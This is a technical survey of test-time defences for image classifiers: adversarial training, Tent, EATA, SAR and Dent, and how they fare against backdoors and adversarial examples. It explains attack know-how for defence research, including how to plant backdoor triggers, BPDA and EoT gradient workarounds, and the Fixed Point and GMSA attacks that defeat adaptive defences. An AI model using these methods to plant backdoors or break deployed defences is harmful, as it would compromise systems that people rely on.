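# Test-time defences against backdoors and adversarial examples

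## The two attacks and what a defender can see after deployment

A test-time defence protects a deployed machine-learning model as it receives inputs, without labelled data or further ordinary training. Research on these defences has concentrated on image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in an image and output a probability for each class on a fixed list. The defences respond to two kinds of attack. In the first, an attacker alters an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In the second, the attacker tampers with the network's training so that a particular pattern in an image later makes the network output a label the attacker chose. This planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger.

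### Adversarial examples

Write f for the classifier, x for an image and y for its true label. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a set of small changes to the pixels, that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

L is the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the true label, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change that δ makes to any pixel. The limit on this change, ε, is called the perturbation budget, and a common choice is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker shift each value by at most 8, and the result looks much the same to a person. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one.

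Real attackers do not have to stay within such a budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but they defend the budget as a research tool because it makes claims testable. They argue that a model that fails within the budget will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

The best-known countermeasure is adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) puts the maximisation inside the training problem. The attacker picks the worst δ for each image, and the trainer picks the parameters that minimise the average loss on the altered images. In practice, the trainer repeatedly generates adversarial examples and trains the model to label them correctly. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the trained model still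 classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks in the paper. Adversarial training requires labelled data and control over the training run, and a defender who comes in after deployment has neither.

### Backdoors

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) were the first to demonstrate a backdoor in a neural network. They took a detector for US traffic signs and added stop signs bearing a small sticker, labelled as speed limits, to its training data. The sticker was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, depending on the experiment. The backdoored detectors classified between 90% and 94% of the stickered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a detector trained only on clean data. They then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled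 it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

A buyer who checks such a model on held-out clean images will find little or nothing wrong, because none of those images contains the trigger. Partial retraining may not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored detector to recognise Swedish signs, it reached 74.9% accuracy on clean signs but 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

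A common formula for a triggered image x' is

x' = (1 − b) · x + b · t

where t is the trigger, b is a mask of the same size as the image, and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where b is 0 the original pixel stays, and where b is 1 the trigger's pixel replaces it. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, use this formula with a mask of zeros and ones, and they allow both mask and trigger to differ from image to image. A local trigger, such as the Post-it, has a mask that covers a small area. A global trigger covers the whole image, and fractional values of b can make it faint: with b at 0.1 everywhere, each pixel is nine parts photograph and one part trigger.

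Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker exploits weaknesses left by non-malicious training and usually has to compute a suitable perturbation. A backdoor attacker does the hard work during training and later only needs to present the trigger. No perturbation budget applies to the trigger, and a local trigger can completely replace the pixels beneath it.

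An adversarial perturbation is small and often tuned to one model, so a modest change to the image or the model might spoil it. A backdoored model responds reliably to the trigger because it was trained to, but the backdoor may occupy an identifiable part of the network. In one of their traffic-sign detectors, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present, which suggests that a defender could find and disable such neurons.

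### What the defender has to work with

Many people who run a model did not train it. Training can take weeks on many processors, so users pay a cloud provider to do it or download a finished network. Guan, Liang and He (2023), in *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing*, point out that most methods for repairing a suspect model need clean labelled images before deployment, for instance 5% of the training set. The original data may be private, or the supplier may not share it. A cloud service may also hide the parameters. In the setting Sun and colleagues study, the defender sends in an image and gets back only a label.

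After deployment, the defender has only the model, or just its answers, and a supply of unlabelled inputs. The defender does not know which inputs an attacker has altered, and may not know whether the model contains a backdoor. How the inputs arrive also limits which methods the defender can use.

A defender who sees one image at a time has no others to compare it with, so any evidence of tampering must come from the image itself, the model's reaction to altered copies of it, or another network trained elsewhere.

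With a batch of images, a defender can compare one image with another. Guan and colleagues locate the backdoor from the differences between clean and triggered images in a batch of about 100. The method needs some triggered images, but an attacker who rarely uses the trigger may leave whole batches clean. For that case, Guan and colleagues pool images from 20 batches.

In a stream, images or batches keep arriving, and each needs a prompt answer. The defender can handle each image independently, as Sun and colleagues do, or carry changes to the model forward from one batch to the next. Carrying changes forward lets the defender accumulate evidence, but mistakes can accumulate too.

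In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) divide the defences by what they change. Input purification changes the image x with a purifier p and passes the result to the unchanged model f, so the prediction is f(p(x)). Model adaptation leaves the image alone and changes the model's parameters, stored statistics or internal activations. Tent, for example, adapts a model by minimising the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident.

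Purification can work even when the model is a black box. Sun and colleagues, for example, purify images with a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in hidden patches of an image. Adaptation usually requires access to the model's internals, but its effect can last. Guan and colleagues object that cleaning every sample slows every prediction, whereas one repair to the network serves all later inputs. A lasting repair makes more sense for a backdoor, which is one planted behaviour, than for adversarial examples, where the attacker can compute a new perturbation against the repaired model.

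### Batch normalisation

Much of test-time adaptation acts on one type of layer. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. For an activation z, a number inside the network, the layer computes

output = γ · (z − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that activation, c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. For deployment Ioffe and Szegedy fixed them at values estimated from the training data, because they wanted the output to depend "only on the input, deterministically".

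Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, instead computed μ and σ² from each test batch, which requires no labels and no change to the weights. Suppose an activation had mean 2 and variance 1 in training, and fog in the test images moves its mean to 5. With the stored statistics, γ = 1 and β = 0, a typical foggy image produces an output of about 3, a value that later layers rarely received in training. With the batch's own mean, it produces about 0, which is typical of what those layers received in training.

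The method improved accuracy on artificially corrupted images, and batches of about 100 were enough for most of the gain. But it reduced accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% on ImageNet-v2, a newly collected test set of ordinary photographs, probably because the stored statistics still described those images well.

A further drawback is that the prediction for one image now depends on the other images in the batch. This matters more once an attacker is involved, because anyone who controls some of those images can influence the predictions for the rest. Nado and colleagues found that they could keep the statistics of a first batch and reuse them for later ones with only a marginal loss, as long as the type of corruption stayed the same. Predictions then no longer depend on the other images in later batches, though they depend heavily on the first batch.

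### Measures of success

Four measures recur in the literature, and each is a share of some set of test images.

| Measure | Images tested | Label that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Images nobody has tampered with | The true label |
| Robust accuracy | Adversarial examples from a stated attack within a stated budget | The true label |
| Attack success rate | Images with the trigger | The attacker's label |
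| Accuracy on triggered images | Images with the trigger | The true label |

The natural baseline for a test-time defence is the static model, which is the same model without the defence. If the static model has already been adversarially trained, the defence may contribute nothing to a high robust accuracy.

The attack success rate alone can mislead, because a backdoor defence can lower it without restoring correct predictions. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 images with a trigger, none from the attacker's target class, an undefended model gives 980 the attacker's label. After a crude purifier blurs every image, the model gives 30 the attacker's label, 550 the true label and 420 some other wrong label. The attack success rate has dropped from 98% to 3%, but accuracy on triggered images is only 55%.

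Sun and colleagues got a result like this when they tried strong blurring on CIFAR-10 against a backdoor whose trigger is a checkerboard in each corner. The attack success rate was 2.5% and accuracy on triggered images was 56.1%.

### Attacks as tests

Robust accuracy depends on who is attacking. A weak attack misses adversarial examples that exist, so a measured figure is only an upper bound on the true one. The usual starting point is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used and which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes as the standard benchmark attack. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

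x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L(f(x), y)))

The gradient ∇L gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, α is the step size, and Π returns the image to the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

PGD can fail because of simple problems such as a badly chosen step size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduces AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and in all but one case found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. They propose it as a minimum test for defences.

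Attackers have two further tools against defences that spoil the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for defences containing a step with no usable gradient. The attacker runs the defence unchanged but replaces that step with a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. A purifier's output closely resembles its input, so the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the purifier did nothing. For randomised defences, the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over many random draws to reduce the effect of chance in any single run. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences at a leading 2018 conference relied on unusable gradients, and they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

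Adaptive attacks are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Carlini and colleagues insist on them because existing attacks were tuned against existing defences and may fail against a new one even if it is not robust. They also hold that a defender should assume the method is public, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each prediction, if it is easy to replace and hard to extract. The strictest tests give the attacker white-box access, which covers the model's parameters and gradients and the workings of the defence. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs.

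A defence that survives one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, almost all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks. They circumvented all thirteen, using simpler attacks than those in the original papers, and concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack alone therefore cannot establish that a defence is robust, and Croce and colleagues add that it was never meant for defences that run an optimisation at test time. An attacker who knows of such a defence can target the whole procedure, including the purifier or adaptation rule. Where predictions depend on a batch, evaluators must also state whether the attacker controls one image or all of them.

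Backdoor attackers use their knowledge of the defence earlier, when they choose the trigger during training. An attacker who expects a particular defence can choose a trigger that it handles badly. Sun and colleagues, for instance, designed their method for local triggers and acknowledge that a trigger covering the whole image would require an additional step.

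## Tent: adapting a model by minimising the entropy of its predictions

Nado and colleagues changed a deployed model by replacing its batch-normalisation statistics, without any learning. Tent, short for "test entropy", adds a small learning step that needs no labels. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) developed it for natural changes in the data, such as camera noise, blur and fog. They did not test it against attacks, and remarked only that test-time adaptation "could help counter such test-time attacks". A later method, Dent, put this idea into practice.

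### One update

Tent works on any trained classifier that outputs probabilities, as long as the operator can compute gradients through it. Each batch of unlabelled images goes through three steps.

1. The network predicts a label for each image, normalising with the current batch's statistics.
2. The operator computes the entropy of each prediction and averages over the B images in the batch: H = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σ_c p_ic log p_ic, where p_ic is the probability that image i belongs to class c.
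3. The operator takes one gradient step on the scale γ and shift β of every batch-normalisation layer and leaves all other parameters alone: γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂H/∂β, where η is the learning rate. (A diagram in the paper prints plus signs here, but lowering the entropy requires a minus.)

With ten classes, the entropy of a prediction runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to about 2.3, when all classes are equally likely. For stability, Wang and colleagues updated only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. When they updated all the parameters instead, the adapted model never did better than the unadapted one. Tent predicts each batch before taking the gradient step, so the step affects only later batches unless the operator runs the same batch again.

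The argument for lowering entropy is based on a correlation. On corrupted photographs, Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and that stronger corruption raised both the entropy and the loss. This correlation does not imply that making a given prediction more confident makes it more accurate. Across 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, the change in entropy after adaptation had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the change in loss.

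### Results on corrupted images

The main experiments used CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which are corrupted copies of standard test sets with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made them by applying 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. At the highest severity, the average error rates on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C were as follows.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
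|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, against 49.9% for new statistics alone. The best earlier result was 47.4%, which required training with adversarial noise and stylised images. Tent's result was a record in 2020, and later methods have since beaten it. It is still a common point of comparison. For example, *Tempora* (2026) includes it among nine adaptation methods tested on ImageNet-C.

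The statistics account for 23.5 of the 26.5 points by which the error fell on CIFAR-10-C, and the entropy step accounts for the other three.

### What the entropy step does to a wrong prediction

Consider a single image, and suppose the operator could adjust its logits freely. Logits are the scores z that the network converts into probabilities p. The gradient of the entropy for class k is

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + H)

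so a descent step adds η p_k (log p_k + H) to that class's logit. H is a weighted average of −log p over the classes, and it cannot be smaller than −log p for the most probable class. The bracket is therefore never negative for the leading class, and its logit rises unless all the probabilities are equal. Any less probable class has a smaller p and a smaller bracket, so its logit rises by less or falls. The leading class stays in the lead whatever the step size. If the prediction was wrong, it stays wrong and becomes more confident.

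With two classes, a prediction's confidence p and its entropy depend only on the gap d between the logits. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the gap is −d · p(1 − p), which here is −2.197 × 0.09, or about −0.198. A gradient descent step of size 1 on the gap widens it to 2.395 and raises the confidence to about 0.916, whether or not the predicted class is correct. The gradient's magnitude is largest at a confidence of about 0.82 and shrinks as the confidence approaches 1, falling to 0.045 at 0.99.

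Any correction must therefore come from something that images share, which in Tent means the normalisation statistics and the scales and shifts. Suppose a batch has four images and two classes, A and B, and the operator can only add the same amount to all four logit gaps. The model assigns three images to B with a gap of 1.5 each, and the fourth to A with a gap of 0.1. One gradient step on the mean entropy, with a learning rate of 1, moves every gap by 0.16 towards B, because the three images together affect the gradient more than the fourth does. The fourth image's prediction changes to B, which corrects a mistake if B is its true label.

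Suppose the model had assigned the fourth image to A with 90% confidence. One step lowers that to 89%, and it takes about 30 steps to change the predicted label. The calculation doesn't use the true labels, so if the image belongs to A, these steps make a correct prediction wrong.

An experiment on ImageNet-C supports the same conclusion. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a variant of Tent called EATA, also tested Tent with a reset, in which the model took one entropy step on a batch, predicted that batch again and then returned to its original parameters. This gave a higher error rate than new statistics alone on all 15 corruption types. With the most severe Gaussian noise, the error was 97.8% without adaptation, 84.5% with new statistics, 85.4% with the resetting version and 71.6% with ordinary Tent. The entropy step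 seems to help only when its effects accumulate over many batches.

### Adversarial and triggered images

Wang and colleagues did not test Tent on attacked images, so its effect on them has to be inferred. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the model misclassifies many of its adversarial examples with high confidence. At 99% confidence in a two-class problem, the gap between the logits is 4.6. The image's own entropy gradient widens this gap slightly, and the rest of the batch would have to change the shared parameters a lot to close it. Normalising with the test batch's statistics might make a perturbation less effective if the attacker computed it with the stored statistics. An attacker who knows about Tent can compute the perturbation with batch statistics instead.

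There is more reason to expect the statistics to have some effect on backdoors. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, compared a backdoored network's activations on the same images with and without the trigger. The trigger shifted the activations of different images in a similar direction, while in a clean network it hardly shifted them at all. For a simplified two-class model, they proved that accuracy on triggered images rises steadily as the normalisation statistics are corrected to reduce this shift, without changing any trained weights.

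Their defence, however, uses a small set of clean images and an estimate of the trigger to work out the correction, and it applies the corrected network only to inputs that the original network assigns to the attacker's class. Tent has neither the clean images nor the estimate, and it computes its statistics from whatever inputs arrive. If a trigger moves an activation by 2 units and 3 images in a batch of 100 carry it, the batch mean moves by only 0.06, and nearly all of the displacement remains. If every image in the batch carried the trigger, the new mean would cancel the displacement, but an attacker has little reason to use the trigger that often. The entropy step does not help either, because it reinforces a triggered image's confident wrong label.

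No one seems to have published a test of Tent on a model known to contain a backdoor. The nearest evidence is in *AdaptGuard*, where Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) adapted backdoored classifiers to a new kind of image with unlabelled data, then measured accuracy on triggered images. One of their two adaptation methods, SHOT, minimises entropy as Tent does, but it also trains on the model's own predicted labels and adds a term that keeps the predictions diverse.

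Adaptation weakened the backdoors but did not remove them. On Office, a collection of photographs of office objects, one trigger was a fixed picture blended faintly into the whole image. SHOT raised accuracy on images with this trigger from 0.7% to 16.8%, while accuracy on clean images after adaptation was 88.4%. With the same kind of trigger on the larger DomainNet126, accuracy recovered more, from 0.4% to 38.7%, compared with 66.3% on clean images. The attack success rate fell quickly early in adaptation, but many of the triggered images were then classified into other wrong classes.

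Sheng and colleagues also computed adversarial examples on the original model, with a budget of 4/255, and tested the adapted model on them. Accuracy on Office was 11.1% after SHOT, even though the attacker had no access to the adapted parameters. SHOT makes many passes over the data and changes far more of the network than Tent does, so Tent would probably weaken either kind of attack less.

### The conditions Tent depends on

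Tent works best when a large batch contains many classes and every image has undergone the same kind of shift. Niu, Wu and colleagues broke these conditions one at a time in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023). They used a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The table gives the accuracy.

| How the images arrive | No adaptation | Tent | EATA |
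|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruption types mixed together | 18.0% | 2.3% | 26.8% |
| One image at a time | 18.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sorted by class | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

An accuracy of 0.1% is no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes. Part of the problem lies in the batch statistics. A mean over foggy, noisy and blurred images describes none of them well, and a single image gives a poor estimate of any mean. If a batch contains only one class, the mean includes the features that distinguish that class, and normalisation subtracts them. The single-image problem is easy to fix if the operator can store earlier images. In the EATA paper, Niu and colleagues kept a sliding window of 32 images, and Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 0.1% to 28.1%.

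Attackers can exploit this dependence on the batch too, as *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) demonstrates.

Tent also needs a reasonable starting point, because its only guide is the model's own predictions. It reduced the error rate of a model trained on photographed house numbers from 18.2% to 10.0% on handwritten digits. For a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, it increased the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent can still help when most predictions are wrong, contrary to the usual description. On Gaussian noise, it improved a model that was wrong on more than four images in five even with new statistics. It probably matters more that the confident predictions are right. In the EATA paper, adapting on the images with the lowest entropy helped most, and adding those with the highest entropy made the result worse, which supports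 this interpretation.

Nor does Tent help with every natural shift. Wang and colleagues saw no improvement on ImageNet-v2 or on CIFAR-10.1, its counterpart for CIFAR-10.

### Collapse to one class

A model that assigns every image to the same class with complete confidence has zero entropy, the best possible score on Tent's objective. Wang and colleagues recognised this risk when minimising the entropy of a single prediction, and relied on batches to prevent it because the same parameters are used for many different images. The four-image example shows that a shared shift can still move every prediction to one class.

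Niu and colleagues observed this collapse in a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes its mean and variance within each image and so does not depend on the batch. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, the model gave more and more images the same label as adaptation went on. The size of the gradient jumped and then fell almost to zero, because a collapsed model's predictions have almost no entropy left to minimise. At a moderate severity, the gradient stayed in a normal range and the model did not collapse. Removing batch normalisation therefore solves the problem of poor statistics, but minimising entropy can still make the model collapse.

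### Filtering out unreliable images: EATA and SAR

EATA limits harmful updates mainly by selecting which images it uses for updates. It ignores any image whose prediction has an entropy above 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes the threshold is 2.76, the entropy of an even split among about 16 of them. EATA gives the remaining images more weight the lower their entropy. A second filter drops images whose predicted probabilities closely resemble a running average of earlier predictions, since they would add little information. On severe Gaussian noise, the entropy filter reduced the error rate from 71.6% to 65.7%, and adding the second filter reduced it to 65.0% while using only 19,121 of the 50,000 images for updates.

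EATA also adds a penalty, β Σᵢ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ°)², for moving each parameter θᵢ away from its original value θᵢ°. Here β is a fixed weight, not the shift in batch normalisation. The importance ωᵢ is an estimate of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's original predictions depend on that parameter. Estimating it requires a few hundred to 2,000 unlabelled images from the original distribution, which a defender may not have. The penalty matters most when adaptation runs for a long time. When Niu and colleagues ran Tent through one corruption type after another without resetting it, its accuracy on both corrupted and clean images fell to 0% after the first three types, while EATA stayed close to its original clean accuracy.

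As the table above shows, EATA copes with mixed corruptions but fails when images arrive singly or in class order, because it still takes its statistics from the batch. SAR, which the same researchers introduced in their 2023 paper, uses networks without batch normalisation and concentrates on collapse. It keeps EATA's entropy threshold and replaces the entropy E(θ) with its worst value nearby:

minimise, over θ, the maximum of E(θ + e) over all e with ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ

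Here θ stands for the adjustable parameters and e for a small change to them. The objective favours parameters near which the entropy changes little, so that one bad update does less damage. As a last resort, SAR restores the original parameters when the moving average of the entropy becomes suspiciously low.

With images in class order, SAR raised the average accuracy of the group-normalised ResNet-50 from 30.6% to 37.2%, while Tent lowered it to 22.0%. On a vision transformer, accuracy was 29.9% without adaptation, 47.3% with Tent and 58.0% with SAR. On snowy images, the transformer reached only 19.7% with the filter and the flatness objective alone, and 49.1% when the reset was added. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a follow-up to SAR, also reports that adaptation was stable except on snow and frost.

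These filters protect against uncertain predictions, but an attacker typically produces confident ones. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on a method called DeYO, which found that spurious features can also produce low-entropy predictions. A spurious feature is one that accompanies a class in the training data without being part of it, such as a typical background. A backdoor trigger is in effect a spurious feature that an attacker planted. A triggered image would therefore probably pass the entropy filter, and EATA would give it a high weight. SAR's reset would not help either, because it restores the original parameters, which contain the backdoor.

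### When adaptation helps, harms or does nothing

Average error rates don't show how much results vary. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) reports results for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with 10,000 images per combination and batches of 200. Tent improved accuracy by an average of 13.29 percentage points, while using new statistics alone improved it by 12.17. As in the original paper, the entropy step contributed a small part of the gain.

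Tent helped most where the model was least accurate. At the highest severity it raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%, and at the lowest from 86.9% to 90.9%. The hardest case was severe impulse noise, where accuracy rose from 27.1% to 67.0%, about three points more than with new statistics alone.

Tent did worse than the unadapted model in 6 of the 75 cases. All six were mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. The largest loss was 1.14 points, for the mildest change in brightness. Replacing the stored statistics alone lost 0.79 points there, so most of the harm came from discarding statistics that still fitted the images, as Nado and colleagues had seen on ImageNet-v2.

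Guha Majumdar and Saha also concluded that EATA was nearly inactive, because its accuracy differed from that of new statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average. Their settings probably caused this. They rejected images whose predictions had a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the running average, and they set the weight of the penalty to 2,000. The EATA paper uses those values for ImageNet, but 0.4 and 1 for CIFAR-10. If the running average is spread evenly over ten classes, its cosine similarity to any prediction is at least 1/√10, or about 0.32, so a threshold of 0.05 rejects every image. With 1,000 classes the minimum is about 0.03, so confident predictions can pass. With EATA's CIFAR-10 settings, Niu and colleagues used about 8,150 of every 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images for updates and got a slightly lower error rate than with Tent, 19.7% against 20.2%.

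Tent's average accuracy over six corruptions rose from 83.8% with batches of 32 to 85.1% with batches of 128, then fell to 84.8% with batches of 512. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest this happened because larger batches give better statistics but allow fewer gradient steps for the same number of images. They did not vary these two factors separately, so the explanation remains untested.

They also ran Tent for 256 batches across the same six corruptions without a reset and saw no collapse. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, accuracy on it was two points higher than the first time. The conditions were much easier than in the EATA paper, where accuracy fell to 0%. On ImageNet-C, each corruption type alone took about 780 updates, and each update used 64 images to represent 1,000 classes. The static model there averaged 18% accuracy at the highest severity, compared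 with 56% on CIFAR-10-C.

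## Dent: entropy minimisation as a defence against adversarial examples

Three of Tent's developers later turned entropy minimisation into a defence against adversarial examples. In *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) introduced Dent, short for "defensive entropy". Most of the experiments added Dent to networks that had already been adversarially trained.

### From Tent to Dent

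Dent solves this problem for each batch of images x:

minimise H(f(g(x; Σ); θ + Δ)) over Σ and Δ

H is the entropy of the predictions, and θ is the original parameters. As in Tent, Δ changes only the scales and shifts of the batch-normalisation layers, and their statistics come from the test batch. Dent adds the function g, which blurs the image, and Σ sets the strength of the blur.

Tent labels each batch before taking a gradient step on it, then keeps the updated parameters for the next batch. Dent takes many steps on one batch (30 in the main experiments), labels that batch with the adapted model, and then restores the original parameters. The reset prevents mistakes from building up across batches, but it also prevents the accumulation of updates that seems to account for most of the benefit of Tent's entropy step on corrupted images.

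A variant called Dent+ gives every image its own scales and shifts, and needs only six steps. It also adds a term to the objective, which becomes

(average of H(pᵢ) over the batch) − H(p̄)

where pᵢ is the prediction for image i and p̄ is the average prediction of the batch. The added term guards against collapse by rewarding a batch whose predictions cover many classes. It also means that the images in a batch still influence each other, even though each has its own parameters.

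The blur mattered only for networks without adversarial training. Wang and colleagues tested one such network on CIFAR-10 with a small budget of 1.5/255. Robust accuracy was 8.8% for the static model and 15.0% after one update to the scales and shifts. With a fixed blur and ten steps it was 37.6%, but the blur lowered clean accuracy from 95.6% to 86.3%. When Dent learned the blur's strength, robust accuracy was 45.4%. Clean accuracy was 92.5%, because the learned blur shrank almost to nothing on clean images. Ten steps took about 26 times as much computation as the static model.

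### The last-move argument

Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker's gradient is always out of date against Dent, because Dent adapts the model after the attacker has chosen each perturbation. When PGD attacks a static model, the gradient at each step comes from the same network that will label the image. Against Dent, the attacker at step t computes the perturbation δᵗ using a gradient from the model as it adapted to the previous perturbation, with parameters θ + Δᵗ⁻¹. Dent then adapts to the new image and labels it with different parameters, θ + Δᵗ.

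They also deny that Dent merely obscures its gradients, as many broken defences did. Its update is smooth, involves no random choices, and helps even with a single step.

The argument is also weaker because Dent makes no random choices. It starts every batch from the same public parameters, so an attacker who knows the batch can run the update and find out exactly which model will label it. The gradient is stale only if the attacker computes it in the standard way, which treats the adapted parameters as fixed even though changing the image also changes them. The attacker may not need to follow the updates at all if one perturbation fools both the original model and its adapted versions.

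### The original results

Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack against Dent on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table names each adversarially trained network after the first author of the paper that introduced it.

| Network | Clean accuracy, static | Robust accuracy, static | With Dent | With Dent+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.6% | 59.5% | 74.7% | 82.3% |
| Wong | 83.3% | 43.2% | 52.3% | 71.8% |
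| Ding | 88.0% | 41.4% | 47.6% | 64.4% |

An improvement of almost 23 points on the Carmon network would have been extraordinary. The figures rose with more steps, and with the batch version the Carmon network reached 68.3% after 20 steps and 76.1% after 40. RobustBench, the public ranking that uses AutoAttack, did not accept Dent, because its rules exclude defences that run an optimisation at test time.

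Wang and colleagues also devised two attacks for Dent. In one, the attacker computes the perturbation offline against the static model before submitting the image, so Dent cannot react during the attack. Against an adversarially trained network, this left a robust accuracy of 50.0%, about the same as the 50.4% under AutoAttack run directly on Dent. The static network scored 42.0%. Against a network with ordinary training and a perturbation budget of 1.5/255, the offline attack was far weaker, leaving 82.5% robust accuracy compared with 21.2% under the direct attack.

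The other attack mixes clean and adversarial images so that the batch statistics and the shared update fit the clean ones. In the most extreme case, the batch contained one adversarial image and 15 clean ones. For every mixture, accuracy on the adversarial images still exceeded the static model's 43.8% within ten steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that the clean images already had low entropy, so the adversarial image determined most of the update.

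Both tests are weaker than they look, because neither searches for perturbations that survive adaptation. The offline attack doesn't use any knowledge of how Dent works, and the mixing attack changes which other images are in the batch without improving the perturbation itself.

### A game between an attacker and a learner

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, made that attempt. Transduction, or transductive learning, means learning from the very inputs that the model has to label. They describe a defence of this kind as a game:

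1. The defender trains a base model F on labelled data D.
2. The attacker takes a clean test batch V with its labels, perturbs each image within the budget to get V', and sends the defender the images alone, U'.
3. The defender runs a learning procedure Γ on what has arrived and obtains an adapted model F* = Γ(F, D, U').
4. A referee measures the accuracy of F* on the perturbed batch.

The attacker knows everything, including F, D and Γ, except any random numbers that Γ draws after step 2, which Chen and colleagues call private randomness. When the game has several rounds, it also matters whether the defender carries anything over between batches, whether the attacker can see it, and who decides the order of the images.

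The attacker wants to solve

maximise L(F*, V') over all V' within the budget, where F* = Γ(F, D, U')

This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another. The attacker has to run the defender's entire learning procedure to score a single candidate batch, and would have to differentiate through that procedure to improve the batch by gradient descent. BPDA doesn't help, because a training run is far more complex than the input purifiers that BPDA defeated.

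### The Fixed Point and Greedy Model Space Attacks

The Fixed Point Attack works around this by repeating two steps. The attacker perturbs the batch to fool the current model, then runs the defender's procedure on the perturbed batch to get a new model, which the next perturbation targets. At the end, the attacker keeps whichever batch did the most damage to the model adapted to it. With no repetitions, this is an ordinary transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another.

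The weakness is that each batch targets a model the defender is about to replace. Suppose batch A fools model 1, and the defender turns model 1 into model 2 by learning from A. The attacker then finds a batch B that fools model 2. But learning from B may return the defender to something like model 1, which B does not fool, so the cycle could repeat forever.

The Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) instead looks for a batch that fools all the models seen so far. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so a batch that fools many adapted versions will probably fool the next one too. In round i the attacker has models F⁽⁰⁾ to F⁽ⁱ⁾ and maximises either their average loss or their smallest loss.

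Using the average loss across models can select a different candidate batch from using the minimum. For example, one candidate might have losses of 9, 9 and 0 on three models, and another might have 5 on each. The first has the higher average, 6 to 5, but it fails entirely on one model, so the second has the higher minimum, 5 to 0. The minimum is harder to optimise, and Chen and colleagues increased its PGD steps in proportion to the number of models.

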